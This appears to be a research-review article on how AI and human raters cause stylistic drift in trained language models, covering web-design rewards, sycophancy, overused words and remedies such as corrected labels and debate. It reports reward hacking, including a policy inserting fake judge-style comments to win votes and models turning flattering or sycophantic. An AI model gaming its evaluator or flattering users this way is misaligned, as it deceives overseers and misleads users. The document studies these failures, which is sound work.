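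Their comparisons with other judges are more informative. Reinforcement learning raised UI2Code^N's scores from o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 9 to 10 points, but raised its score from GLM-4.5V, the model the training judge was built from, by only 6. If the policy had mainly learned to exploit weaknesses of the training judge, the GLM-4.5V score should have risen the most. However, GLM-4.5V already gave the starting model the highest score of the four, so that score had less room to rise.

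Human ratings also suggest that training did not exploit the AI judge. On 80 difficult pages, two annotators preferred UI2Code^N's copy to Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 52.5% of comparisons and Gemini's in 35%, while the AI judge rated the two models almost even. An exploited judge would normally favor the trained model more than people do, but this one favored it less. In a separate test with 69 requests to edit existing pages, people rated the version before reinforcement learning 4.60 out of 5 on average and the version after it 4.87.

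The judge and the human raters agreed less about single pages than about models. Three people scored UI2Code^N's copies of the 80 pages, and their average ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with the judge's scores and a rank correlation of 0.44. The judge could separate good copies from bad ones but was less reliable about small differences between copies, which can have as much influence as large ones under GRPO.

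The choice of scorer mattered a lot. In one comparison, Yang and colleagues rewarded the policy for similarity as measured by CLIP, an older model that summarises an image's content as a list of numbers. The policy then did worse on two benchmarks than it had before reinforcement learning. CLIP often gives similar scores to pages with similar content but very different layouts. A vision-language judge did better, and the tournament did better still.

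### Better pages that look more alike

Choubey and colleagues provide the best evidence of how training affects design, because they compared the trained model with its own starting point and used expert judges. They trained a 4-billion-parameter code model that worked on each page for up to 20 turns. It could edit files, rebuild the page and read a written description of the result, including the size of each heading and whether any element was cut off, but it never saw an image of the page.

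Depending on the task, the reward combined tests of function, measurements of the rendered page, scores from AI judges, and comparisons among eight attempts at the same task. The researchers required each visual measurement and judge criterion to pass four tests before it could enter the reward:

- When the signal differed between two pages, it had to favour the one that experts preferred at least 85% of the time.
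- Its score had to fall when the researchers damaged the relevant feature and recover after a repair, in at least 90% of cases.
- It could prefer a page built to game it over a page that experts preferred in at most 20% of cases.
- It had to give stable results when the researchers repeated the measurement.

Seven of the 16 measurements passed, including text contrast, spacing and consistent text sizes. So did six of the ten criteria for the AI judges. Alignment, two other measures of composition and a measure of colour discipline failed. The reward was therefore strongest on qualities with explicit rules and weakest on the overall impression of a page.

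On kinds of task the policy had not been trained on, designers preferred its pages to the starting model's in 60% of 400 blind comparisons (95% interval 55.1% to 64.7%), so the preference is unlikely to be chance. The average of six automatic quality measures rose from 0.598 to 0.700. The gain in reward stayed within 0.045 of the gain with experts, inside the 0.05 limit the researchers had set in advance.

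The trained model failed only one of Choubey and colleagues' seven criteria. A measure of how distinct its pages were from one another was meant to hold steady or rise, but it fell from 0.47 to 0.454. The fall is small, and they give no interval for it. The measure also fell to 0.45 for a control model, which they trained by copying finished pages, then with DPO and a short GRPO stage, so the loss may have little to do with this particular reward.

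The researchers attribute the sameness to a reward that did nothing to discourage it. In tasks that asked for a page in a named artistic style, AI judges supplied 80% of the reward, and the researchers think these judges favoured a central taste. They had built two signals to counteract this. One looked for common default choices. The other, called "slop distance", measured how far a page was from the starting model's average page, scaled by how much each feature normally varies. For example, if that model's buttons have an average corner radius of 12 pixels with a standard deviation of 2, a radius of 18 is three standard deviations from the average.

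Neither signal could pass a test based on agreement with experts, because an unusual page is not necessarily a better one. The experts also judged one pair of pages at a time, so they could not notice a layout that recurred across many pages, just as a rater who judges single answers cannot notice a recurring phrase.

Changing the prompt had the opposite effect. Choubey and colleagues automatically rewrote the untrained model's prompt, and the new version told the model to choose an explicit design direction. Distinctiveness rose to 0.53, and designers preferred the resulting pages to those made with the original prompt in 55% of comparisons. The untrained model could evidently produce more varied pages than it did by default.

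The trained model scored 78.4 on AesCoder's benchmark, up from 75.0 before training but still 3.5 points behind the small AesCoder. GPT-5 judges the benchmark and also supplied most of AesCoder's reward, so the gap doesn't establish that AesCoder's pages are better. Designers would need to compare the two models' pages directly to settle that.

### Do AI-made sites share a look?

People often complain that AI-made sites all have purple gradients, a large centred heading and a row of rounded cards. AI-made sites may use these features more than human-made sites do, or people may notice them only when they suspect AI. If AI-made sites do use them more, the cause may be an AI judge's preferences or something else.

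The experiments above offer only indirect evidence that the look exists. Choubey and colleagues thought the problem serious enough to build a detector for common defaults, and their distinctiveness scores show that training and prompts can change how varied a model's pages are. But they give no distinctiveness score for pages by human designers, who also use templates and follow fashions. Without that comparison, a score of 0.47 can't show that AI-made pages are unusually alike. None of the four projects reports how often its pages used purple or a gradient.

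Some benchmarks would not reveal the look even if it existed. The prompts in WebGen-R1's main benchmark specify the design. One asks for a poker site with an azure background and midnight blue elements, so the output of a model that follows instructions doesn't show which colours it would have chosen itself. The project's second benchmark includes short requests such as "Make me a clone of WhatsApp Chat App", which leave more to the model, but naming an existing product also suggests its colours.

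A better test would give models and human designers the same 200 short briefs for invented businesses, with no mention of style in the briefs. A program could extract the colours, gradients and layout from each finished page. Comparing the two groups would show whether purple is more common in AI-made pages, and by how much. The briefs should be the same because a software company and a funeral home are likely to use different colours whoever designs their sites.

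The evidence about cause is also thin. The most suggestive detail comes from AesCoder. Xiao and colleagues say that their screenshot judge assessed the effective use of "lighting, transparency, and gradients", but in the printed instructions they asked it only whether a page is appealing, modern and professionally designed. For a comparison run in which the judge read the code instead of a screenshot, they explicitly told it to value gradient-coloured text, transparent moving backgrounds and floating effects, and to prefer rich designs to plain ones. At least some developers have therefore directly asked AI judges to reward gradients, though not specifically purple ones.

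That comparison run doesn't suggest that more decoration reliably earns higher scores. For the smaller model, the screenshot judge gave the resulting pages 25.20 out of 30 for aesthetics, compared with 26.19 for pages from the main run and 25.27 for pages from before reinforcement learning. Either the explicit prompt failed to produce more decoration, or the screenshot judge didn't reward it. Counting gradients in the pages from all three versions would show which. The count wouldn't isolate the prompt's effect, because the main run also rewarded pages for working properly, but it would be an easy first step.

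A shared look could also appear before any judge gives a reward. WebGen-R1 first trained on 600 sites written by GPT-4.1, and AesCoder trained on pages by GPT-5 and another large model. Both models could have picked up stylistic patterns from those examples. WebGen-R1 also had to use a fixed starting template and, for complex or reusable parts of a page, the Ant Design component library. Those requirements alone would make its sites look alike. More generally, a model may repeat what was common in its training data.

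Even without any rater or reward, a model trained on varied examples can produce uniform pages. Suppose 30% of the sites it learned from are purple and no other colour accounts for more than 20%. If the model always picks the most probable colour, every site it makes will be purple unless the prompt specifies another colour.

It is harder to decide whether purple is a fault than whether it is common. The measure of colour discipline was among those that failed Choubey and colleagues' tests, and they cite research in which designers agreed more about typography than about colour harmony. A purple gradient may be a reasonable choice on a single page, and the complaint is mostly that it appears on so many.

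Testing for a judge's influence would be fairly easy, because a program can change a page's colours without altering anything else. A researcher could first ask judges and people to compare purple pages with otherwise identical pages in other colours, then train two copies of a model with the same prompts and the same judge. For the first copy, the judge would see the real screenshots. For the second, it would see screenshots with every hue shifted by 120 degrees around the colour wheel, which makes green look purple and purple look orange. If the judge's preference for purple is the cause, the first copy should drift towards purple and the second towards green. If both become more purple, something else must be the cause.

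## Would human raters cause the same drift?

Human raters can cause drift too. When Meta trained a chatbot on its users' heart reactions, its tone became bubblier and it began saying goodbye for no reason. In the experiments that compare AI and human labels most directly, answers grew longer with both. People liked the two resulting models equally in one experiment and somewhat preferred the one trained on human labels in another. None of these experiments tracked a range of stylistic habits, so AI raters could still make some habits worse than human raters do.

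### The same answers with different labels

A fair comparison of human and AI raters requires both to label the same pairs, because preference datasets vary in how their paired answers differ. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared several human-labelled datasets and found that one answer used more bold or italic text than the other in 60% of pairs from general chatbot arena data, but in only 2% of pairs from PRISM, a dataset about value-laden topics. A reward model trained on PRISM could learn little about bold text, whether humans or an AI labelled the pairs.

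Lee and colleagues met this condition in 2023. They took pairs that people had already labelled and had PaLM 2 L, a large Google model, label them again. They trained one reward model on each set of labels, then trained a much smaller PaLM 2 model against each. The table shows how often human evaluators preferred one policy's output to another's, before and after a statistical correction for length:

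| Comparison | Uncorrected | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI labels over starting model | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human labels over starting model | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI labels over human labels | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI labels over starting model | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: human labels over starting model | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI labels over human labels | 52% | 50% |

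Training on AI labels and training on human labels lengthened summaries almost equally. The starting model's summaries averaged 132 characters, compared with 164 after training on AI labels and 161 after training on human labels. AI labels did better on a third task, avoiding harmful replies. Evaluators judged 88% of replies harmless after training on AI labels, compared with 76% after training on human labels and 64% for the starting model.

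Lee and colleagues noticed that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details in its summaries, such as an author's age. The policy trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences, and several of its summaries ended with "How do I get over this?" though the original post didn't ask that. The repeated question looks like a verbal habit, but nobody counted how often it appeared. In a blind test on 70 examples, evaluators found no significant difference between the two policies' summaries in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

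The design may also have hidden some drift. Lee and colleagues used a language model's preferences to help choose the final version of each policy, so an AI judge influenced both runs. Both policies also learned to end summaries with stray full stops and spaces, which the researchers removed before people saw the summaries.

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found a small advantage for human labels. They had crowdworkers and GPT-4 compare the answers that a 7-billion-parameter Llama model gave to 10,000 instructions. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three people about as often as another person did (65% against 66%). They then trained a policy on each set of labels and had people compare its answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The starting model won 44% of these comparisons, the policy trained on GPT-4's labels won 50%, and the one trained on human labels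 won 55%.

With 805 test instructions, the five-point gap is about twice its standard error. It may also reflect an advantage for the model trained on human labels, since the same small pool of crowdworkers supplied those labels and the final judgements.

Dubois and colleagues also increased the amount of optimisation in steps. The win rate rose and then fell when humans supplied both the labels and the evaluation, but only rose when GPT-4 supplied both. This doesn't show that GPT-4's labels are safer to optimise against, because GPT-4 was also the judge. Human evaluation of the later stages of the GPT-4 run would have settled the question, but the published human results cover only one version of that policy.

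In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a small set of human labels to correct a large set of AI labels. They report that this brought policies close to the performance of one trained entirely on human labels, and that it beat simply mixing the two kinds of label. The need for a correction suggests that it matters whether the labeller is a human or an AI, but the reported advantage is in overall performance, which could come from accuracy as easily as from style.

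### Drift under human feedback

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest demonstration that people's reactions can cause drift. Users of Meta's chatbot can leave a heart on a message, and do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. The versions differed only in the weight given to this reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

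In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 on hearts and by 28% with a weight of 0.3. The tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, while the average length changed by no more than 2%. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% with no weight on hearts to 2.0% with a weight of 0.1 and 2.8% with a weight of 0.3. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish.

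The cause is in the training data. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. If 0.72% of all messages contained the word, about 1.4% of those with hearts did. The most heavily trained model used it in 2.8% of its messages, so training pushed the rate above that of the rewarded examples. This is causal Goodhart, because goodbyes are correlated with pleasant conversations but don't cause them to be pleasant.

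It is less clear that people disliked the result. Hearts increased, but they come from a tiny share of messages and don't measure mild annoyance. The helpfulness reward model, trained on annotators' preferences, scored the version with the most weight on hearts 16% lower.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

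Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, and the automated evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. This fits the idea that people can enjoy a style in a short trial and object to it later. The episode is weaker evidence about causes than Meta's experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment. The company also doesn't say whether the main reward came from people or AI raters. If it came from AI raters, they were restraining the drift in this case.

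Researchers have long suspected that ordinary human preference labels also teach models to agree with users. A standard reference is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), who found sycophancy in all five of the assistants they studied. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested the explanation on three human-labelled datasets, using an AI grader to score how far each answer agreed with the user:

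| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to the site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

They call the preference for agreement weak, and much of it appeared when the user was right. But training can greatly amplify a weak preference. In HH-RLHF, when one answer agreed with the user more than the other, raters chose it 59% of the time, which is odds of 1.43 to 1. At β = 0.1, the formula for the best policy would multiply the odds of the more agreeable answer by about 35. The same calculation for Community Alignment gives a factor of only 2.7. These figures are rough because agreeing with a correct claim also makes an answer more accurate, and accuracy may explain part of the preference.

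The three groups also differed in when they preferred agreement. On moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, Chatbot Arena's visitors favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly against it. Replacing an AI rater with human raters could therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on who they are and what the developer asks them to judge.

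### Do people like the overused words?

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether human labels could explain why chatbots overuse certain words. They had two versions of a small Llama model, the base model trained only to predict text and the finished assistant, continue the same scientific abstracts. They listed the words that the assistant used more often, then built 30 pairs of abstracts that matched in topic and length but differed in how many of these words they contained. They left out "delve" and other well-known examples because readers might recognise them.

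The participants came mostly from African countries where English is widely used, because AI companies often recruit labellers in such countries. They chose the version with more of the listed words in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings. Juzek and Ward call this highly significant, but their main test treats every rating as independent, even though each participant rated up to 20 pairs. Their second analysis allows for differences between participants and between abstracts. It gives the same 52.4%, with a standard error of about 1.6 points, but tests whether that rate differs from zero instead of from 50%, the rate expected if people had no preference. The result is only 1.5 standard errors above 50% and could easily be chance.

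"Nuanced" had the largest increase but fits the explanation worst. The assistant used it about 84 times as often as the base model did, yet participants chose the word-heavy version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for other pairs. Readers may have come to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing, in which case labellers a few years earlier might have liked it. The study didn't include AI raters, so it can't show whether they would have favoured these words more. In the public datasets that Zamaraeva and colleagues examined, human labellers favoured "rather than" more strongly than AI labellers did.

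### Causes other than the labels

Some habits may come from pretraining, the stage that produces the base model. A habit that came entirely from pretraining should already appear in the base model's text, but "nuanced" occurred less than once per million words there and 51 times per million in the assistant's text. Juzek and Ward also compared the assistant's abstracts with the human originals. The assistant used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of them significantly more often than the human authors had.

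Pretraining could still have an indirect effect. The base model may have learned a polished academic register in which "nuanced" is common, and later training may select that register without any rater favouring the word itself. One test would be to give the base model a few polished abstracts that don't contain "nuanced" as examples. If the word became common in its continuations, much of the increase could come from a change of register.

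Supervised fine-tuning could also have caused the overused words, because the finished Llama assistant went through both it and preference training. Juzek and Ward argue that supervised fine-tuning isn't known to cause overused words. But Peng and colleagues found that a Chinese version of "not X, but Y" became more common after supervised fine-tuning in all five model families they tested.

The example answers used for fine-tuning may already contain a habit, as they did with the goblins. OpenAI says it fine-tunes on ideal responses written "by humans or existing models". To measure how much of a habit comes from copying, researchers could train two copies of a base model, one on answers written by people and the other on a model's answers to the same prompts. The habit should appear in the second copy before any preference training.

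Human raters may also prefer familiar text, a tendency suggested earlier as a reason why AI raters favour their own writing. The paper that introduced Verbalized Sampling, a way of prompting a model for more varied answers, calls this typicality bias. If the reward for an answer includes α times the logarithm of its probability under the starting model, then by the optimal-policy formula, training raises that probability to the power 1 + α/β. Common answers then become more common and rare ones rarer, even if they are equally good.

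For example, suppose two answers differ only in one phrase, and the starting model uses the common phrase 60% of the time and the rare one 40%. With α at 0.1, a rater would choose the common phrase in only 51% of comparisons, but the trained policy would use it 69% of the time at β = 0.1 and 92% of the time at β = 0.02. These values are invented, but the calculation is the same for human and AI raters.

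Typicality bias, a preference for familiar text, can explain why a model's answers narrow to a few stock forms. It does not explain the rise of "nuanced" well, because the word was very rare in the base model and the bias should have made it rarer. To measure the bias, researchers could take pairs of answers that people have judged equally accurate and check whether raters prefer the answer to which a base model assigns a higher probability. Giving the same pairs to human and AI raters would show which group has the stronger bias.

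Finally, instructions can change a model's manner without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph description of the user before a question designed to invite agreement. Across 14 models, this raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A description of a different person had little effect. The GPT-4o update may have involved a related cause, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company had also adjusted the model's default personality. Running the same model with and without such instructions shows how much of its behaviour depends on them. However, a reward used to train a personality can leave habits that persist after the personality prompt is removed, as may have happened with the goblins.

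### What might be particular to AI raters?

One likely difference is that a single AI rater can supply every label. Suppose individual raters' leanings towards cheerful closing lines, measured as a reward gap, vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. At β = 0.1, training on labels from one rater with a typical leaning of 0.3 would multiply the odds of a cheerful line by about 20. If 16 such raters shared the work, their average leaning would typically be about 0.075, and training would multiply the odds by about 2. Averaging would not remove a leaning that most raters shared, such as a preference for longer answers.

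Dubois and colleagues came close to testing this. They built a pool of 13 simulated annotators from several models and prompts, then randomly reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human inconsistency. The resulting policy beat Davinci003 in only 43% of human comparisons, compared with 50% for the policy trained on a single GPT-4 annotator. But the reversed labels make it impossible to isolate the effect of using varied annotators. Averaging different tastes cancels a bias, whereas random reversals only weaken it, turning a 55% preference for cheerful lines into 52.5%. They also weaken the preference for better answers, which leaves the reward model with less to learn from.

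A cleaner test would train separate policies on the same pairs, labeled by one person, by many people, by one model, and by several models from different developers. If the policies trained on one person's labels and on one model's labels both picked up odd habits, the problem would be relying on a single rater. If the habits appeared with both sets of AI labels but neither set of human labels, the problem would be something AI raters have in common.

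AI raters may also be related to the policy they train. Models tend to rate their own writing highly, so related raters might reinforce the policy's existing habits. Lee and colleagues' results offer some reassurance, because their raters and policies all belonged to the PaLM 2 family. On helpful dialogue, they even used the starting policy itself as the rater, and people preferred the trained version to the original 66% of the time. But they didn't test an unrelated rater of similar ability for comparison or measure whether the policy's existing habits grew stronger.

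A developer can also change every label from an AI rater by editing its instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write rubrics for them. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small Llama model with GRPO against judges using each of these rubrics, and against judges using rubrics for the opposite values.

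After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the chosen values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of answers, and those trained on the opposites in 36.9%. The figure for models trained with a neutral judge was 37.9%. The effect was small but in the same direction for all 20 values, whereas results for randomly picked values were mixed. An AI rater's instructions can therefore cause drift that nobody asked for. People weren't given the same rubrics, so human labellers following them might have produced as much sycophancy.

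Cheap labels could matter even if AI raters had the same tastes as people. Dubois and colleagues spent $3,000 on 10,000 human labels. At the prices they report, the same money would have bought about 500,000 simulated ones. Developers can use the extra labels to train for longer, and in the rubric experiment the gap between the two groups of models grew from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000. But Gao and colleagues found that extra labels can also make a reward model more accurate, which would reduce some kinds of exploitation.

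Lee et al. and Dubois et al. gave human and AI raters the same number of pairs to label. That is the right way to isolate the effect of who gives the labels, but it leaves out the effect of their price. To measure that, a developer could spend the same amount on each kind of label, train a model on each for as long as the budget allows, and have a new group of people compare large sets of answers from the two models.

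## How can drift be detected and reduced?

Developers can detect drift by counting stylistic features at each stage of training, and find out whether it matters by having people compare outputs blind. Several remedies reduce a known bias or habit, but much of the evidence for them comes from AI judges, and correcting one feature can make another worse.

### Counting features during training

In the simplest check, the developer runs a fixed set of prompts through the starting model and each saved version (a checkpoint), counts features such as headings or cheerful closing lines, and compares their rates with those in human writing of the same kind. A program can do the counting, so it is practical to check enough answers to detect small changes. With a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% of answers to 10% requires about 435 answers from each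 version. A rise from 1% to 2% requires about 2,300.

Both comparisons are needed, because a feature can become more common during training and still be rarer than in human writing, as the Chinese "not X, but Y" phrase was in most of the open models that Peng and colleagues tested. A comparison with human writing alone also can't identify the cause. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines emphatic self-correction, as in "good, indeed excellent", in human and chatbot text, but without a base model it can't show whether preference training caused the overuse. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) is better designed to show this because it follows fiction from one model family through four stages: the base model, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also controls the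 topic by giving a base model and its trained version the same opening from a human text, then comparing both continuations with the original. The trained models' continuations shared fewer long word sequences with a large collection of human writing than the base models' did.

Developers can find a model's stylistic habits without knowing them in advance by comparing its output with human text. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,000 pieces of creative writing generated by each of several models, dividing the frequency of every word and short phrase by its frequency in human text. Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people did, and described hearts hammering against ribs about 1,200 times as often. The overused words and phrases differed a lot between model families, so each family needs its own search.

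These ratios depend heavily on the human text used for comparison. Paech and colleagues compared phrases against fiction from Reddit and Project Gutenberg, but single words against a general frequency list. "Stammered" appeared at 2,043 times the human rate, partly because the word is more common in stories than in other writing. The ratios also don't measure how much a pattern annoys readers. Some models used "It's not X, it's Y" only 6.3 times as often as human writers, but it may bother readers more than a rare name with a higher ratio.

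### How many comparisons are enough?

To find out whether people mind a change, a developer has to show them outputs from two versions of the model without identifying the versions. The number of comparisons needed depends on how strong the preference is. If a share p of readers' choices would favour one version, the usual normal approximation gives:

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

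| True preference for one version | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |

These numbers again assume a 5% two-sided test with an 80% chance of detecting the preference. They exclude ties and treat every comparison as independent. If each reader judges 20 pairs and a reader's verdicts have a correlation of 0.05, the developer needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many comparisons. Detecting a 60% preference would then take about 380. Part of the budget should also go to comparing whole sets of answers, as proposed earlier.

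### Which qualities do readers object to?

"Slop" is a popular word for low-quality AI text, but people use it for many different faults. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 experts in fields such as writing, linguistics and language processing to define it. They grouped the answers into seven faults: irrelevance, too little information for the length, factual errors, bias, repetitive or formulaic structure, incoherence, and unsuitable tone, which includes wordiness and needlessly difficult vocabulary.

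Three professional copy-editors then read news articles, some by people and some by AI, and short AI answers to search queries. They first decided whether each text was slop, then highlighted its faults. All seven faults predicted whether they called a text slop, and the strongest predictors were irrelevance, thin information and tone. In news articles, the significant predictors were incoherence, tone, irrelevance, thin information and bias. In the short answers, they were factual errors and poor structure. Much of what these readers called slop was therefore a lack of substance, which a developer can't fix by removing stock phrases or bullet points.

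The copy-editors often highlighted the same passages, with 64% to 80% of highlights overlapping, depending on the pair of editors. But they hardly agreed on which texts were slop overall. Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.12 to 0.11, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The editors evidently noticed similar problems but differed on how many made a text slop. A developer would probably get more consistent labels by asking readers to mark passages than by asking them to judge the whole text.

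GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini did badly with the same guide. They called only 3% to 8% of the texts slop, compared with about 34% for people, and their agreement with people was no better than chance. These results alone are not strong evidence against the models, because the copy-editors barely agreed with each other. The highlighted passages are a fairer test. Only 8% to 16% of the text that GPT-5 highlighted matched people's highlights, depending on which of Shaib and colleagues' figures is used. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned for the task reached 32%.

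When the researchers asked GPT-5 about one fault at a time, it picked out faulty news articles no better than random choice would have. It found at least one fault in 80% of the articles. People had marked a fault in 81% of those, compared with 82% of all the articles. Newer models may be better at this, but until someone shows that they are, an AI model's failure to find slop is weak evidence that a text has none.

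### Correcting the labels

If a reward model has learned to favor jargon, a developer can add training pairs in which the rejected answer contains jargon and the preferred one doesn't. Bharadwaj and colleagues started with pairs from the Skywork collection in which neither answer had the feature. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to add it, and the preferred answer stayed the same. They then fine-tuned their reward models on a mix of these altered pairs and ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena.

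Across the five features they tested, the share of pairs on which the reward models disagreed with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the models' and people's rates of choosing the version with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The averages hide a mixed result:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
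|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Agreement with the user | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

The correction made the reward models match human preferences less well on lists, because their preference for lists was already about as strong as people's. In the altered pairs, the feature appears only in the losing answer, so the reward model learns that it is always bad. The method can reduce a preference, but a developer needs human judgements to know whether that preference is too strong. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy on the corrected reward models, so it isn't known how much drift the correction would prevent.

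Length correction usually changes the score instead of the labels. The simplest version subtracts a fixed amount for every word. *CoLD* (2025), which deals with mathematical reasoning, also subtracts a small learned model's estimate of how much of the score comes from wordy phrasing. The per-word penalty is still useful because the model can be unreliable on answers much longer than any it was trained on.

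Choosing the right strength for a length correction is difficult. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), another work on mathematics, calls length bias "harmless to read and unsafe to optimize against", because a policy can change the length of its answers much more easily than their accuracy. In its experiments, whether answers grew or shrank during training depended on the strength of the correction. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that several recent reward models were overcorrected. Their developers curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and the models now tend to prefer short wrong answers to correct ones.

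### Improving the rater

A developer can also give the rater better information about what makes writing good. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used 1,282 paragraphs written by AI and then edited by experts. Each edited version is treated as better than its original. The two versions usually share most of their content, so it is easier to see why one won than it would be with two unrelated answers. The experts also scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing, which shows how much it improved.

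The researchers trained reward models on 1,000 of these pairs and tested them on 4,729 judgements of writing quality, most of them by experts. The best reward model chose the preferred text 74% of the time. General-purpose language models, including reasoning models, did little better than chance when simply asked to choose, and did especially badly when one text was by a person. In one example, a model chose its own imitation over a passage by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux.

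They then used the reward model to choose among several AI revisions of a draft. Nine experienced writers agreed with its preferences 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the scores differed by more than one point. This is one of the few remedies that people have assessed. The main concern is that the reward model may have learned to recognise human editing rather than good writing, since the edited text won every training pair. If so, it would do well on comparisons between human and AI text for the wrong reason. Choosing among a few revisions also puts less pressure on a reward model than reinforcement learning does, so the model might still fail as a training reward.

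A reward model trained on fixed examples becomes less reliable as the policy's writing changes. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, therefore updated the rater during training. Their basic procedure was to train the policy until an expert's scores began to fall, collect the expert's written critiques of the policy's current outputs, use these to improve the rater, and resume training. They found overoptimisation hard to undo, so the timing of these updates matters.

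In one of their two tests, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories and the same model served as the rater. The "expert" was not a person but a stronger AI model, Claude Opus 4.1. Training directly on Opus's scores raised them by 39 points out of 100. The table shows how much of that gain cheaper methods achieved:

| Rater | Share of the gain | Expert judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen with the expert's instructions | 8% | Only to decide when to stop |
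| Qwen with a rubric based on critiques | Up to 35% | About 1/50 as many |
| Qwen fine-tuned on critiques | About 80% | As few as 1/20 |
| Qwen fine-tuned on more critiques | 100% | About 1/3 |

The written critiques made a large difference. The policy overoptimised within 200 steps of every update when the rater learned only from Opus's scores, but a rater trained only on the critiques did as well as one trained on both. In the other test, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for research on AI alignment. Fine-tuning the rater on critiques recovered the whole gain with a tenth of the expert judgements, but using rubrics did no better than leaving the rater uncorrected.

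Even the reduced number of critiques would be expensive to collect from human experts. By Ye and Benton's ratios, 80% of the gain on stories takes about 7,500 critiques, or nearly 1,900 hours of work at 15 minutes each. The experiment also doesn't show that people would like the stories, because updating the rater brings it closer to Opus's taste, which may differ from theirs. Prolonged training on Opus's own scores also made the outputs lose their variety, and the researchers had to stop those runs by hand.

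### Adding a critic

The remedies so far try to correct the rater's errors. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, instead left a weak judge unchanged and gave it an opponent's arguments. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested this on mathematics rather than style so that they could check every answer. They used the correct answers only to measure progress and to train one comparison model.

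The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers never updated. The judge itself solved about 67% of the held-out problems. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

In the baseline, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The policy's reward was the share of votes in its favour. This reward rose throughout training, while accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The policy had learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% almost all did. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

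In the debate version, the same policy also learned to play a critic, which read each solution and argued against it before the judge voted. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge's ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones held steady for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
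|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

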